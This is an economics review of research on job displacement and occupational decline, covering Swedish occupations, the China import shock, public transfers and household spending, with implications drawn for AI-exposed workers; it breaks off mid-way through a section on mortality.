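An AI-exposed occupation is one with many tasks that AI could do or already does, but people in these occupations also lose jobs for reasons other than AI. The comparison with other displaced workers removes the effect of a bad year for the whole economy, but not the effect of a slump in industries that employ many exposed workers, such as software. Researchers could check whether workers displaced from the same occupations in 2016–21, before the current AI tools existed, also took longer to find work. If they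 did, AI could not explain all of the extra month.

### What happens to everyone in a declining occupation

The estimates from Goldman and from Braxton and Taska cover only people who lost a job. To predict outcomes for everyone in an occupation, we also need to include people who keep their jobs and people who leave before any layoffs.

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed Swedish workers from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013, whether or not they lost a job. To find declining occupations, they compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of a US government careers handbook and chose those where US employment had fallen by more than 25%. They matched these to detailed Swedish job categories, which let them separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. About 13% of Swedish employees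 in 1985 worked in an occupation that later declined, such as telephone operator, typist, machine fitter or seamstress, and 8% worked in one whose decline was linked to technology.

Over the 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total and spent about six months less in work than people of the same sex, age, education, pay and county. When Edin and colleagues compared these workers with people in similar occupations and industries, the gaps shrank to just under 2% of earnings and about two months of work. Losses were broadly similar under three separate measures of whether technology had replaced an occupation.

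These losses built up slowly. The comparison within similar occupations and industries showed no earnings loss in the first five to ten years. Yearly losses were largest around the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, which agrees with what Goldman found in the United States.

Edin and colleagues regard their estimated loss of 2 to 5% as an upper limit. They compared declining occupations with others that probably gained from new technology, so part of the gap may reflect those gains. The estimate could also be too low, because people who leave a declining occupation may crowd into similar ones and hold down pay there. When the researchers excluded groups that contained both declining and non-declining occupations, the estimated loss rose only slightly, to 3 to 6%.

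For comparison, Davis and von Wachter found that US men displaced in mass layoffs lost about 12% of their potential earnings over twenty years. There are several reasons why the average loss in a declining Swedish occupation was so much smaller:

- **Most of the decline did not require layoffs.** Employers could hire fewer people and let others retire. Only 29% of all the Swedish workers were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, so even healthy occupations had a lot of turnover.
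- **People could leave early.** Working in a declining occupation reduced the chance of still being in it in 2013 by 11 percentage points, compared with similar workers elsewhere. Some of them had moved to another occupation before they had to.
- **The job losses were spread out.** A mass layoff can damage a whole local economy at once, which makes it harder for the displaced workers to find new jobs.
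- **The comparison groups differ.** The Swedish one includes people who later lost jobs for other reasons, whereas Davis and von Wachter's is limited to workers in more secure jobs.

Large individual losses can produce a small average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an occupation's decline causes an extra 15 out of every 100 workers to lose their jobs, and that each of them loses 20% of their future earnings. If the other 85 lose 1% because their pay grows more slowly, the average loss is slightly under 4%. Multiplying the loss from a layoff by the number of people in AI-exposed occupations would therefore greatly exaggerate the total damage, unless nearly all of them were laid off.

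Swedish policy may also have helped, because Sweden spends heavily on retraining and job search, and there is some evidence that its occupational retraining raises earnings. But Edin and colleagues also report similarly modest average losses, though less precisely estimated, in an earlier study of the United States, so generous support is probably not the whole explanation.

The more serious problem with applying the Swedish result to AI is that these occupations declined slowly, over about thirty years, which gave many workers time to retire or change careers in the ordinary way.

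### People who keep their jobs can lose too

New technology can reduce workers' earnings even without a layoff. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the wording of US patents with descriptions of the tasks in different jobs, then followed the earnings of people already in those jobs. Technology that saved labour predicted lower earnings and a higher risk of job loss for all types of worker. Technology that made workers more productive predicted higher employment and total pay in the occupation, but losses for older and highly paid workers. This fits Braxton and Taska's model, in which an occupation can prosper while some of the people trained in its old methods fall behind.

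Petrova and colleagues found that industrial robots also made it harder for US workers to move into better-paid occupations. Using more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017, they estimated the "career value" of a job, the present value of the lifetime earnings someone can expect after starting in it. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values in an area by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of this loss came from lower wages and the rest from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. A forecast based only on displaced workers would omit these losses.

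Leaving a declining occupation early may help. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) separated Swedish workers in routine jobs by how much they would lose by moving to their next-best occupation. Generalists, who had little to lose, often moved, and their wages later grew about as fast as those of comparable workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

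This seems to contradict the US finding that displaced workers who change occupation lose the most. The results probably differ because Ek's generalists mostly moved to good alternatives, while many of the displaced Americans changed occupation because they could no longer find work in their old one. Advising every worker in an exposed occupation to switch would therefore be a mistake, because a specialist with no comparable alternative might take an immediate pay cut to avoid a layoff that would never have happened.

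### Who loses most?

Studies disagree about whether education reduces the earnings losses that follow displacement. In the April Goldman study, younger, college-educated and urban workers had ten-year cumulative earnings losses about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers. Mei and Rindels suggest this is because these groups change occupation more easily and move into more analytical work. But the Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024) reports that ten years after a displacement of any kind, US graduates earned 36% less than graduates who had kept their jobs, while the gap for people without a bachelor's degree was 18%.

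| | Whose losses? | Compared with whom? | Differences by education or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, April 2026, reported by Lichtenberg | US workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking | Other technology-displaced workers | Losses about half as large for graduates and for younger workers |
| Chicago Fed | US workers aged 25–55 displaced for any reason, 1989–2019 | Workers with the same level of education who were not displaced that year | After ten years, 36% for graduates and 18% for others |
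| Braxton and Taska | US displaced workers who had found new jobs | Displaced workers from occupations with slower-rising software requirements | Extra loss of 3.2% at both education levels, 3.2% at ages 25–44 and 3.4% at ages 45–65 |
| Petrova and colleagues | All US workers in areas exposed to robots | Areas with less exposure | Similar at all education levels, and largest for people with 6–20 years' experience |

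The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Graduates could lose more than other workers from an ordinary layoff and still lose less when the cause is technology, if they learn new methods more easily. But Braxton and Taska found that the extra loss from rising software requirements was almost the same for people with and without two years of college, which counts against this explanation.

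The choice of comparison group could matter more, because it can change whether graduates or non-graduates appear to lose more. Pay usually grows faster for graduates, so a displaced graduate has more growth to miss. Suppose that over ten years pay rises 40% for graduates who keep their jobs, 15% for non-graduates who keep theirs, and 20% for all workers who keep their jobs. A displaced graduate's pay rises 10%, and a displaced non-graduate's pay doesn't rise. Compared with people of the same education, the graduate is 30 percentage points behind and the non-graduate is 15 points behind. Compared with all workers, the graduate is 10 points behind and the non-graduate is 20. If Goldman measured losses against all workers, this could explain much of the disagreement.

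The Chicago Fed result is also rather uncertain. *Job Displacement in the United States by Race, Education, and Parental Income* (Gelrud Shiro and Butcher, 2022), the full study, uses a household survey that recorded only about 250 job losses among graduates, or 1.2% of about 20,400 yearly observations. The margins of error for graduates and non-graduates overlap, and Gelrud Shiro and Butcher warn against strong conclusions. The survey also groups layoffs with firings, so some of these people may have lost their jobs for poor work. It recorded too few plant closures to repeat the education comparison using closures alone.

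Some of the first-year results are also hard to reconcile. Graduates' working time fell by about 1,000 hours, compared with 600 for other workers, and the change in hourly pay did not clearly differ between the two groups. Graduates' earnings should therefore have fallen by more, yet they fell by 49%, compared with 59% for non-graduates. Small samples can easily produce inconsistencies like this, so it would be unwise to base a forecast on the assumption that graduates lose twice as much as non-graduates, or half as much.

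Groups of workers differ more clearly in their risk of losing a job than in the size of their losses afterwards. Workers without a bachelor's degree were 67% more likely to be displaced in a given year than graduates (2.0% compared with 1.2%). Black workers were also 67% more likely to be displaced than white workers, although their percentage losses afterwards were nearly identical. AI could change the difference in risk by education if it mainly affects office and professional work.

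In the early evidence on AI, younger workers who lost a job fared better than older ones. In the October study, displaced workers from AI-exposed jobs took longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, by about five weeks if they were 35 or over and about three weeks if they were under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime. If the comparison group includes all ages, part of the age difference in delay arises because older people usually take longer to find work. The results also leave out young people whom employers never hired.

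How much a worker loses may also depend on their pay relative to others in the same occupation. In Sweden, people in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation lost 8 to 11% of their career earnings, at least twice the average loss. Edin and colleagues suggest that the best typists left because they could find other good jobs, while the weakest stayed until they were displaced and then took longer to find other work. Braxton and Taska also estimate a larger extra loss for US workers who had earned less than the median for their occupation, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Kogan and colleagues, however, found that highly paid workers were among the main losers when technology made an occupation more productive. The lowest-paid people in an occupation may be most at risk when its jobs disappear, and the highest-paid when the jobs remain but experience with the old methods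 loses its value.

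## What did competition from Chinese imports do to workers and places?

Competition from Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment in the most exposed parts of the United States for almost twenty years. Total employment in those places eventually more than recovered, mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in other industries. Many workers who started out in exposed industries lost earnings for years, and public benefits replaced only a small part of the income that exposed areas lost.

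Economists call this episode the China shock. It resembles gradual automation more closely than a plant closure does, because the competition grew over more than a decade. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share of the manufactured goods used in the United States at 0.7% in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, after which it levelled off. US manufacturing jobs fell from 18.3 million to 13.9 million between 1991 and 2007, although imports were only one of the causes.

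The same industries stayed under pressure throughout. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *Trade Adjustment* that only 1% of manufacturing workers were in industries that moved between the most exposed third and the least exposed third from one decade to the next. Workers therefore had to adjust to a shock that was still growing. Some were laid off, some kept their jobs but earned less, and many young people never got a factory job.

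Factories cluster in particular towns, so the job losses from Chinese imports did too. Office work is more spread out, so losses from AI would be less concentrated. That could make it easier for displaced workers to find other jobs nearby, but it would also leave them fewer unaffected places to move to.

### How researchers measured exposure

A worker's exposure depends on the industry they worked in before the imports arrived. If researchers used the current industry instead, people who had already left a struggling one would look as if they had never been exposed. A place's exposure is an average across its industries:

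exposureᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × ΔMⱼ ÷ (Yⱼ + Mⱼ − Xⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of employment in place i at the start, and ΔMⱼ is the national increase in imports from China in that industry. The denominator is the value of the industry's goods used in the United States at the start, which is domestic output (Y) plus imports (M) minus exports (X).

Between 1991 and 2007, exposure to Chinese imports rose by 15.2 percentage points in furniture and wood products and by 0.6 points in food and tobacco. If a town had 20% of its jobs in manufacturing, all in furniture, its exposure would have risen by 0.20 × 15.2, or about 3 points. If those jobs were all in food, the rise would have been about 0.1 points. Comparing two such towns helps separate the effect of Chinese competition from the general decline of manufacturing, because both have the same share of jobs in manufacturing.

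Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which helps US factories too. To exclude this effect, the researchers used only the part of the increase they could predict from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. In a basic version of *Trade Adjustment*'s analysis, this correction raised the estimated loss from 20% to 38% of a year's pay.

These methods estimate how much worse exposed places or workers did than less exposed ones, not the effect on the whole country. Suppose an exposed town loses 4% of its jobs and an unexposed town of the same size loses none. The gap is 4 percentage points, and the two towns together lose jobs. The gap would also be 4 points if the exposed town lost 1% and the unexposed town gained 3% because its firms could buy cheaper imported parts, but the two towns together would then gain jobs.

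Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, attribute a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. They compared places with more and less exposure to imports, so their national figure assumes that places with no exposure neither gained nor lost jobs because of that competition. Studies that compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI have the same limitation.

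### What happened to workers in exposed industries

*Trade Adjustment* used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991, including about 106,000 in manufacturing. It compared a manufacturing worker whose industry was more exposed than 75% of the others with one whose industry was more exposed than only 25%. Exposure grew by 7.3 percentage points in the first industry and 0.6 in the second.

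From 1992 to 2007, the more exposed worker earned less than the less exposed worker by a total of 46% of one year's starting pay. For a worker who started at $50,000, that is about $23,000 over sixteen years. The loss grew every year, and nearly two-thirds of it came after 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and its exports began to grow faster.

The 46% loss is much smaller than the 1.7 years of pay that Davis and von Wachter found men lost when displaced in mass layoffs, partly because it also covers people who never lost a job. The less exposed worker also faced some Chinese competition.

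Few people went a whole calendar year without pay. Most of the loss came from years when people worked but earned less. The shortfall was about 2.6% of starting pay a year. The records don't include hours, so three months without a job look the same as a pay cut.

These industries might have been declining before China became a major exporter, so Autor and colleagues tested whether later exposure to China predicted workers' earnings from 1976 to 1991. The estimated effect was less than a tenth as large as their main estimate and could easily have been due to chance.

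The average combines groups with very different outcomes. The table below makes the same comparison between a more exposed and a less exposed industry for each group.

| Workers, by position before the shock | Total loss over 16 years, as a share of one year's starting pay |
|---|---|
| All steady workers | 46% |
| Lowest-paid third of their age group | 122% |
| Middle third | 66% |
| Highest-paid third | about 1%, indistinguishable from zero |
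| Less than five years with their employer | 101% |
| Five years or more with their employer | 12% |

Highly paid workers lost about as large a share of their pay at their original employer as low-paid workers did, but they made up nearly all of that loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing. Low-paid workers tended to find jobs in other manufacturing industries, where they often faced Chinese competition again. If everyone who left their first employer had also left manufacturing, workers' later exposure to that competition would have been 60% lower.

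Exposure to Chinese imports also made low-paid workers more likely to leave during a mass layoff, while highly paid workers tended to leave before one. When competition grows slowly, workers have time to leave before layoffs, but those with better alternatives seem to make more use of that time.

Workers with fewer years of service lost more from import competition, whereas losses from mass layoffs tend to rise with tenure. Younger and older workers had similar losses, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Seniority may protect workers while an employer shrinks slowly, but it can't when the whole plant closes. A forecast for gradual automation that considers only long-tenured workers could therefore miss some of the people who lose most.

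### Places recovered, but largely with different workers

*Places versus people* covers 2000 to 2019 and uses pay records from 43 states. It divides the states into commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. The table compares a zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average with a zone of average exposure. Job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

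| Difference from an average zone | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | about −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 equals about one-seventh of the factory jobs a typical zone had in 2000. Growth in other industries did not make up for it until after 2010.

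Employment rose but the employment rate fell, because the working-age population grew faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a zone starts with 1,000 working-age people, of whom 700 work. If it gains 21 jobs and 45 working-age residents, 721 out of 1,045 people have jobs, and the employment rate falls from 70% to 69%. The fall in the employment rate is less certain for 2019 than for 2010, because the 2019 estimate is not statistically significant.

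Former factory workers filled few of the new jobs. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), moves from manufacturing into other local industries account for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment and 6% of the job growth in those industries. People who had been under 18 in 2000 contributed most to that growth. Adults who had not been working in the 43 states studied in 2000 were the next largest group, and many of them were immigrants in their first US job.

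The new jobs were also worse paid. About 62% of the net growth was in jobs that paid no more than the lowest-paid third of US jobs did in 2000, and much of it was in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. More than 95% of the net gain went to college graduates. Employment among people without a degree did not catch up with that in less exposed places until 2019, and by then fewer of them had well-paid jobs.

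More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the industry, so much of it did not require layoffs, as in Sweden's declining occupations. By 2019, exposure to Chinese imports had almost no effect on the number of former factory workers who were out of work.

Fewer workers than usual left exposed zones for jobs elsewhere, and fewer arrived, although economists had expected people to leave places that were losing jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that some people couldn't afford to move or didn't want to leave their families, that housing had become cheaper where they were, or that the places they might have moved to were also losing jobs. Their data can't show which reason mattered most.

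For every 100 people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 in a zone one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports, about 2.5 more had moved into another local industry by 2019, 1.2 fewer were still in local manufacturing, and 1.6 fewer worked in a different zone. Their employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower in 2010 but had mostly recovered by 2019.

Job quality recovered less. Workers who started in the lowest-paid or middle third became less likely to reach the top third, including those in the middle third who stayed in local manufacturing. Workers who started in the top third had nearly caught up by 2019. A rise in local employment is therefore weak evidence that the households that lost income have regained it.

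The size of the rebound is still unexplained. Autor and colleagues suggest that ageing factory workers stayed in the area and retired, and that their Social Security and Medicare payments then supported local health care jobs. Health and education account for more than half of the gross job gains, which is consistent with this explanation, but Autor and colleagues present it as a question for future research.

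Some of the rebound may have had other causes. Working-age populations grew about 5% more in exposed zones than in other zones, but the difference falls to 3% after adjusting for either each zone's population growth from 1970 to 1990 or its age structure in 1990. Autor and colleagues reply that growth in exposed zones was slow at first and only accelerated around 2010, so it can't just be an older trend continuing.

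### How much did public benefits make up?

*The China Syndrome*, which covers 1990 to 2007, found that weekly wages outside manufacturing also fell, by about 0.8% for each $1,000 increase in Chinese imports per worker. This was probably because former factory workers were competing for those jobs and local people had less to spend. Average wages within manufacturing did not clearly change, perhaps because the least productive workers were the ones who left.

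Household wage and salary income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker. Public transfers rose by $58 per resident:

| Type of transfer | Extra dollars per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 |
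| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) | $0.23 |
| All transfers, including types not listed | $57.73 |

The $58 in transfers is per resident and the $549 in lost wages is per working-age adult, so the two can't be compared directly. About 64% of residents were of working age, so $58 per resident is about $90 per working-age adult. Transfers offset roughly 16% of the lost wages, or about 11% without medical benefits, which families can't spend on rent or food.

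Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme designed for workers displaced by trade, contributed least to the increase in benefits. Disability benefits rose more than thirty times as much. Most people who start receiving disability benefits continue until they retire or die. The estimates for disability benefits and income assistance are fairly precise, but the increases in medical benefits, unemployment benefits and TAA could be due to chance.

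Records for individual workers in *Trade Adjustment* also show a small effect, with disability benefits replacing about 5% of the earnings that steady workers lost. Those records don't include unemployment benefits or food stamps, so total support would have been higher.

### Did gains elsewhere outweigh the losses?

The losses above don't account for the lower prices that Chinese imports brought consumers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *The China shock* acknowledges consumer benefits alongside "substantial adjustment costs", and their *The China Syndrome* says that the total gains from trade should be positive. Their argument is that the losses fell on particular people, such as laid-off furniture workers, while cheaper goods also benefited neighbours whose jobs were never at risk.

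They also estimate that by 2007 the adjustment was costing the US economy about $112 a year per resident through involuntary joblessness, and about $33 through the taxes needed to pay for extra transfers. These costs should disappear as the affected workers retire, while the gains from trade should last.

Other US industries could have gained from cheaper parts or from selling more to China. When Autor and colleagues subtracted imports of parts and materials from their measure, the estimated fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population shrank from 0.60 to 0.49 percentage points per $1,000. Subtracting US exports to China instead reduced it to 0.45. Both estimates are still clearly different from zero.

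Their evidence on household income is weaker than their evidence on factory job losses. The estimated fall in wage income was 2.1% in the main analysis, 1.4% after subtracting exports, and 1.2% after subtracting parts and materials. The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

A more fundamental objection is that globalisation may have increased US manufacturing employment overall, as Feenstra and colleagues concluded in 2019. Autor and colleagues reply in *Places versus people* that this is hard to reconcile with the large fall in manufacturing employment in those years. I don't find that reply decisive, because employment might have fallen further without trade. Comparing more and less exposed places can't show whether globalisation raised or lowered manufacturing employment overall.

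Some companies that closed factories also expanded their service operations. Bloom and colleagues (2024) found that about 40% of the shift in jobs from manufacturing to services between 1997 and 2007 happened within the same firms. But few factory workers in exposed areas changed industry, so firms must have filled most of the new service jobs with other people. An employer that replaces some staff with AI and hires for different roles could likewise report stable employment while the workers it replaced lose income.

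Germany lost fewer manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition than the United States did, because its exports to China grew strongly. But German workers in industries that competed with Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than similar workers in other industries. If AI creates enough new demand, a country could avoid a large fall in total employment, but many people in the most affected jobs could still end up earning less.

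## What happens to a household's spending, health and children after a job loss?

Household spending usually falls much less than income after a job loss, because families save less or draw on money they already have. Over two years, Danish households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. Families with few savings cut more, and US families make a second, larger cut if their unemployment benefits run out. Men who lost long-held jobs in US mass layoffs had a higher risk of death for at least twenty years. Findings on depression, divorce and children's later earnings differ more from country to country.

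### How much should a household cut back?

Economists use the term consumption smoothing for keeping spending steady when income falls. In the simplest model, a household knows how long its loss will last, can save and borrow without interest, and wants to spend the same amount every year. It should therefore spread the whole loss evenly over the years it is planning for. If income falls by L a year for T years, and the household plans over N years, then:

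yearly cut in spending = L × T ÷ N

Suppose a couple plans over 20 years and loses $10,000 a year of after-tax income.

| | Loss lasts 2 years | Loss lasts all 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total income lost | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cut in spending, every year | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Savings used in each of the first two years | $9,000 | $0 |
| Spending cut in the first two years, as a share of income lost | 10% | 100% |

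The couple can cover most of a two-year loss from savings and rebuild them at $1,000 a year afterwards. If the loss is permanent, savings can only delay the cut in spending. If the couple wrongly expect their old income to return and cut spending by only $1,000 a year for five years, they will have to cut it by $13,000 a year for the next fifteen.

A displaced worker's earnings loss usually has a temporary part and a lasting part. The man in the earlier example, who earned $50,000 and lost his job in a recession, loses $19,500 in the first year and $184,500 over twenty years, an average of about $9,200 a year. According to the model, his household should cut its spending by about $9,200 immediately and cover the other $10,300 of the first-year loss from savings. Leaving aside taxes and benefits, the spending cut over the first two years would be roughly 60% of his lost earnings.

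Many families don't have the savings to follow this plan. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, estimate that the median US household receiving unemployment benefits has about $4,100 in liquid assets (money it can access quickly). The couple with the two-year loss would need $18,000. With only $4,100 and no credit, they would have to cut their spending by about 80% of the lost income, even though the loss is temporary.

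### What Danish households did

The most complete account of how families cope with a job loss is *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which links customer records from Denmark's largest bank to government data on pay, benefits, debts and families. It follows 10,002 people who lost a steady job between July 2010 and December 2015, from 18 months before the loss to 24 months after. Because people lost their jobs at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of a job loss from changes that affected everyone in a given month.

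The lost wages equaled about 6.9 months of the household's earlier disposable income. Government transfers replaced two-thirds of that, leaving a loss of about 2.4 months' income. For a household with $5,000 a month in disposable income, that is $11,800 over the whole period.

| How the household covered the loss | Share of lost income | Amount, for a household with $5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
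| Saving less, or drawing on deposits and securities | 49% | $5,800 |
| Spending less | 30% | $3,600 |
| Money from family and friends, and other income | 10% | $1,150 |
| Higher pay for the partner | 7% | $800 |
| Borrowing more or repaying less debt | just under 5% | $500 |

Andersen and colleagues estimated each item separately, and the items add up to almost exactly the lost income, so they probably didn't miss any large source of money. Some of the estimates are imprecise. The 10% from family, friends and other income, for example, could be due to chance.

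The largest item includes money that households would otherwise have saved. Many had been adding to their bank balances before the job loss. They drew on those balances in the first month, but later they mostly saved less than before. A family can therefore get through two years with its bank balance intact and still have less for retirement than it would have had.

Total spending dropped 6% when the job ended and stayed 4 to 5% below its earlier level. Households kept paying their utility bills but cut back heavily on restaurants and bars. They cut grocery spending by about the same percentage as total spending, which suggests that their living standards fell rather than that they were just putting off big purchases.

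In *How households self-insure against job loss*, a summary of this research, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2021) note that families mostly respond by moving money between years, and infer that families largely treat a job loss as temporary. If so, many are too optimistic, because two years after the job loss the gap in the worker's own pay was still almost half its initial size.

The 30% average conceals large differences between households:

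| Household before the job loss | Income lost after transfers, in months of earlier income | Spending cut, as a share of income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets below two months' income | 2.2 | 41% |
| Liquid assets of at least two months' income | 2.9 | 11% |
| Single adult | 3.6 | 36% |
| Couple | 1.5 | 22% |
| Worker under 47 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Worker over 47 | 2.7 | 22% |

Older workers lost more income but cut their spending less, because they had more savings. The margins of error are wide, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

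A small cut in spending doesn't always mean a family is comfortable. Households that spent a large part of their budget on groceries cut spending by only 19% of the lost income, presumably because they had few luxuries to give up. They had little saved, and relied more than other households on partners' pay (14%) and on private transfers and other income (26%).

### Why US families with few savings may cut more

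At first, US households seem to react much as Danish ones do. Ganong and Noel used bank records for about 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. These households cut spending on things like groceries, fuel and meals out by 6% at the start of unemployment, close to the initial Danish drop in total spending.

The two countries differ more after six months. Danish workers can receive unemployment benefits for up to two years, while most US states pay them for about six months. US households' spending fell by less than 1% a month during the benefit period, then dropped by 12% when benefits ended. This second drop affected only people who were still out of work. They bought fewer groceries and spent less on medical co-payments and at drugstores. Their spending stayed low for at least five months.

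The timing suggests that the end of the benefits caused the drop. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months, spending fell after four months. More people also found work around the time their benefits ended, but Ganong and Noel calculate that the increase was far too small to explain the fall in spending.

The drop is also hard to explain with the simple model, because households could see the loss of income coming. Someone who can't borrow may have to cut spending when income falls unexpectedly, but can still save before a fall with a known date. Ganong and Noel could reproduce the sharp drop only by assuming that some households, about a third of those still unemployed when benefits ended, care much more about spending now than later.

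Households with the least liquid assets cut spending the most, both when unemployment began and when benefits ended. The Danish average of 30% is therefore probably too low for a US family with little saved and a long period of unemployment. The 41% figure for Danish families with few savings is a better starting point, but those families also had up to two years of benefits.

### Does a warning help?

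Gradual automation might give families more time to prepare than a sudden plant closure. Danish white-collar workers, who get at least three months' notice, began to cut their spending as early as five months before their pay stopped. Blue-collar workers can get as little as one day's notice, and they spent about as usual until the month they lost their jobs. *The Long-Run Consumption Effects of Earnings Shocks* (Stephens, 2001) also found that US households cut back before a job loss as the risk of losing the job rose.

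Cutting back before a job loss doesn't seem to make the eventual fall in spending much smaller. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, Stephens used a survey that asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs. Their answers helped predict who would lose a job, but he found little evidence that spending fell less when the household had expected the loss. News that AI may affect an occupation is much vaguer than a dismissal notice or the end date of a benefit, so it would be unwise to assume that families in exposed occupations will save enough in advance.

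### The long-run cost shows up mostly in savings

US families that lose a job also seem to protect their spending in the long run, at the expense of their wealth. In *Wealth and Consumption After Job Displacement*, Barnette (2023) studied 5,169 US household heads, nearly all living with a partner, in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Households that lost a job spent about 2% less than similar households when the loss occurred and 4% less at least twelve years later. Neither difference is clearly different from zero.

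Households that lost a job had 14% less wealth at first and 18% less after at least twelve years. Excluding home equity, the long-run gap was 23%. For a household that would otherwise have had $200,000 in total wealth, an 18% loss is $36,000. A forecast of spending alone would miss most of this loss.

Barnette compared these results with a standard model of lifetime saving, in which households cut their spending considerably and their wealth recovers. Real households made much smaller cuts, and their wealth didn't recover. The model fit the wealth data better when Barnette assumed that people get used to a standard of living and find it painful to give up.

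Other data give some support for the lasting fall in wealth. Barnette cites a Norwegian study in which workers used up 11 to 12% of their wealth in the two to four years after a mass layoff, and a US study in which workers in their fifties or early sixties had 8 to 13% less wealth seven or more years after a job loss.

The size of the fall in spending is less certain. Stephens (2001) found that food consumption fell by nearly 10%, using an earlier part of the same US survey, when food was the main spending it recorded. Barnette's newer data cover about 70% of household spending, and he estimates a drop of only 3 to 4% for food. Both found that spending falls by less than income. Koo's *Essays on Job Displacement and Earnings Volatility* (2017) found the same for US families after a husband's job loss between 1999 and 2013.

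Research on income losses of all kinds also finds that spending falls by much less than income. *Consumption Partial Insurance* (2023) estimates that 17% of a very large, permanent fall in US income reaches household spending, compared with 9% of an equally large rise. The share is higher for larger losses. But 17% is still far below the 100% in the simple model, so a lasting loss of earnings shouldn't be converted dollar for dollar into lower spending.

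These long-run estimates are probably too low for some households, though. Barnette leaves out single people and stops following a household head after a divorce. In Denmark, single people lost more than twice as much of their household income as people in couples, and cut their spending more for each krone lost.

### How much can a partner make up?

The added-worker effect occurs when someone works more because their partner has lost a job. In Denmark, partners' extra pay covered 17% of the income lost in couples, or 7% across all households. The extra pay came entirely from partners who already had jobs and earned more in them. Andersen and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of partners with jobs.

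A partner's existing pay protects a household more than any extra work the partner takes on after the job loss. A job loss cost single people 3.6 months of their earlier household income, compared with 1.5 months for people in couples, before counting the partner's extra earnings. This protection is weaker when the same shock threatens both jobs. Andersen and colleagues left out couples who worked for the same firm, so their results provide little evidence about couples who are both translators, or both customer-service agents, and face automation at the same time.

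It also matters which partner loses the job. In *Recovering from Displacement*, Mai and Horn used US pay records linked to census data to follow about 79,000 married or cohabiting men and women who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2007 and 2017. They compared each of them with a similar worker whose firm had no mass layoff. They measured how well the displaced workers themselves recovered, not how much their partners helped.

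Over the next five years, the men earned about $1,830 less per quarter than expected and the women about $1,300 less, in 2010 dollars. Both losses were about 11% of earlier earnings. In the first year, women's employment fell by about 12 percentage points, more than men's.

Women's losses varied widely around the average. Women who had earned more than their partner had lasting losses much like men's. Mothers who had earned less than their partner and had school-age children often did better, and some earned more than before the layoff, especially if they found a new job within the same quarter. Mothers of children under three had the largest losses.

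Mai and Horn suggest that mothers can work more once their children need less care, which would explain why the age of the youngest child matters so much. That doesn't mean the layoff helped these families, since some mothers might have moved to better-paid work anyway, and those who found jobs quickly may have had the best prospects.

The gap between husbands' and wives' losses after a job loss depends on the country. Mai and Horn cite German research in which wives lost about 35% more than their husbands, and having children widened the gap. They note that German women are much more likely to work part time. US forecasts should therefore not use German estimates for mothers, or vice versa.

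### When families fall behind on their debts

Some families can't cover the lost income from savings, a partner's pay or help from relatives. In Denmark, the share of displaced workers behind on a debt rose by 0.5 percentage points by the end of the second calendar year after the job loss. About 5% of the population is normally behind, so this is an increase of about 10%.

The figure covers all debts to Danish lenders, so it isn't a rate of missed mortgage payments. It is also a poor guide to the United States, where benefits end sooner. A few Danish homeowners lowered their monthly payments by switching to interest-only or adjustable-rate mortgages. Andersen and colleagues cite US research showing that many unemployed homeowners would like to refinance but can't because they have no job.

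### Why do more displaced workers die early?

Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania pay records that Jacobson and colleagues had used to national death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, and compared those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986 with the rest. In simplified form, their model is:

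ln(pᵢₜ ÷ (1 − pᵢₜ)) = βDᵢₜ + δxᵢ + age effects + year effects

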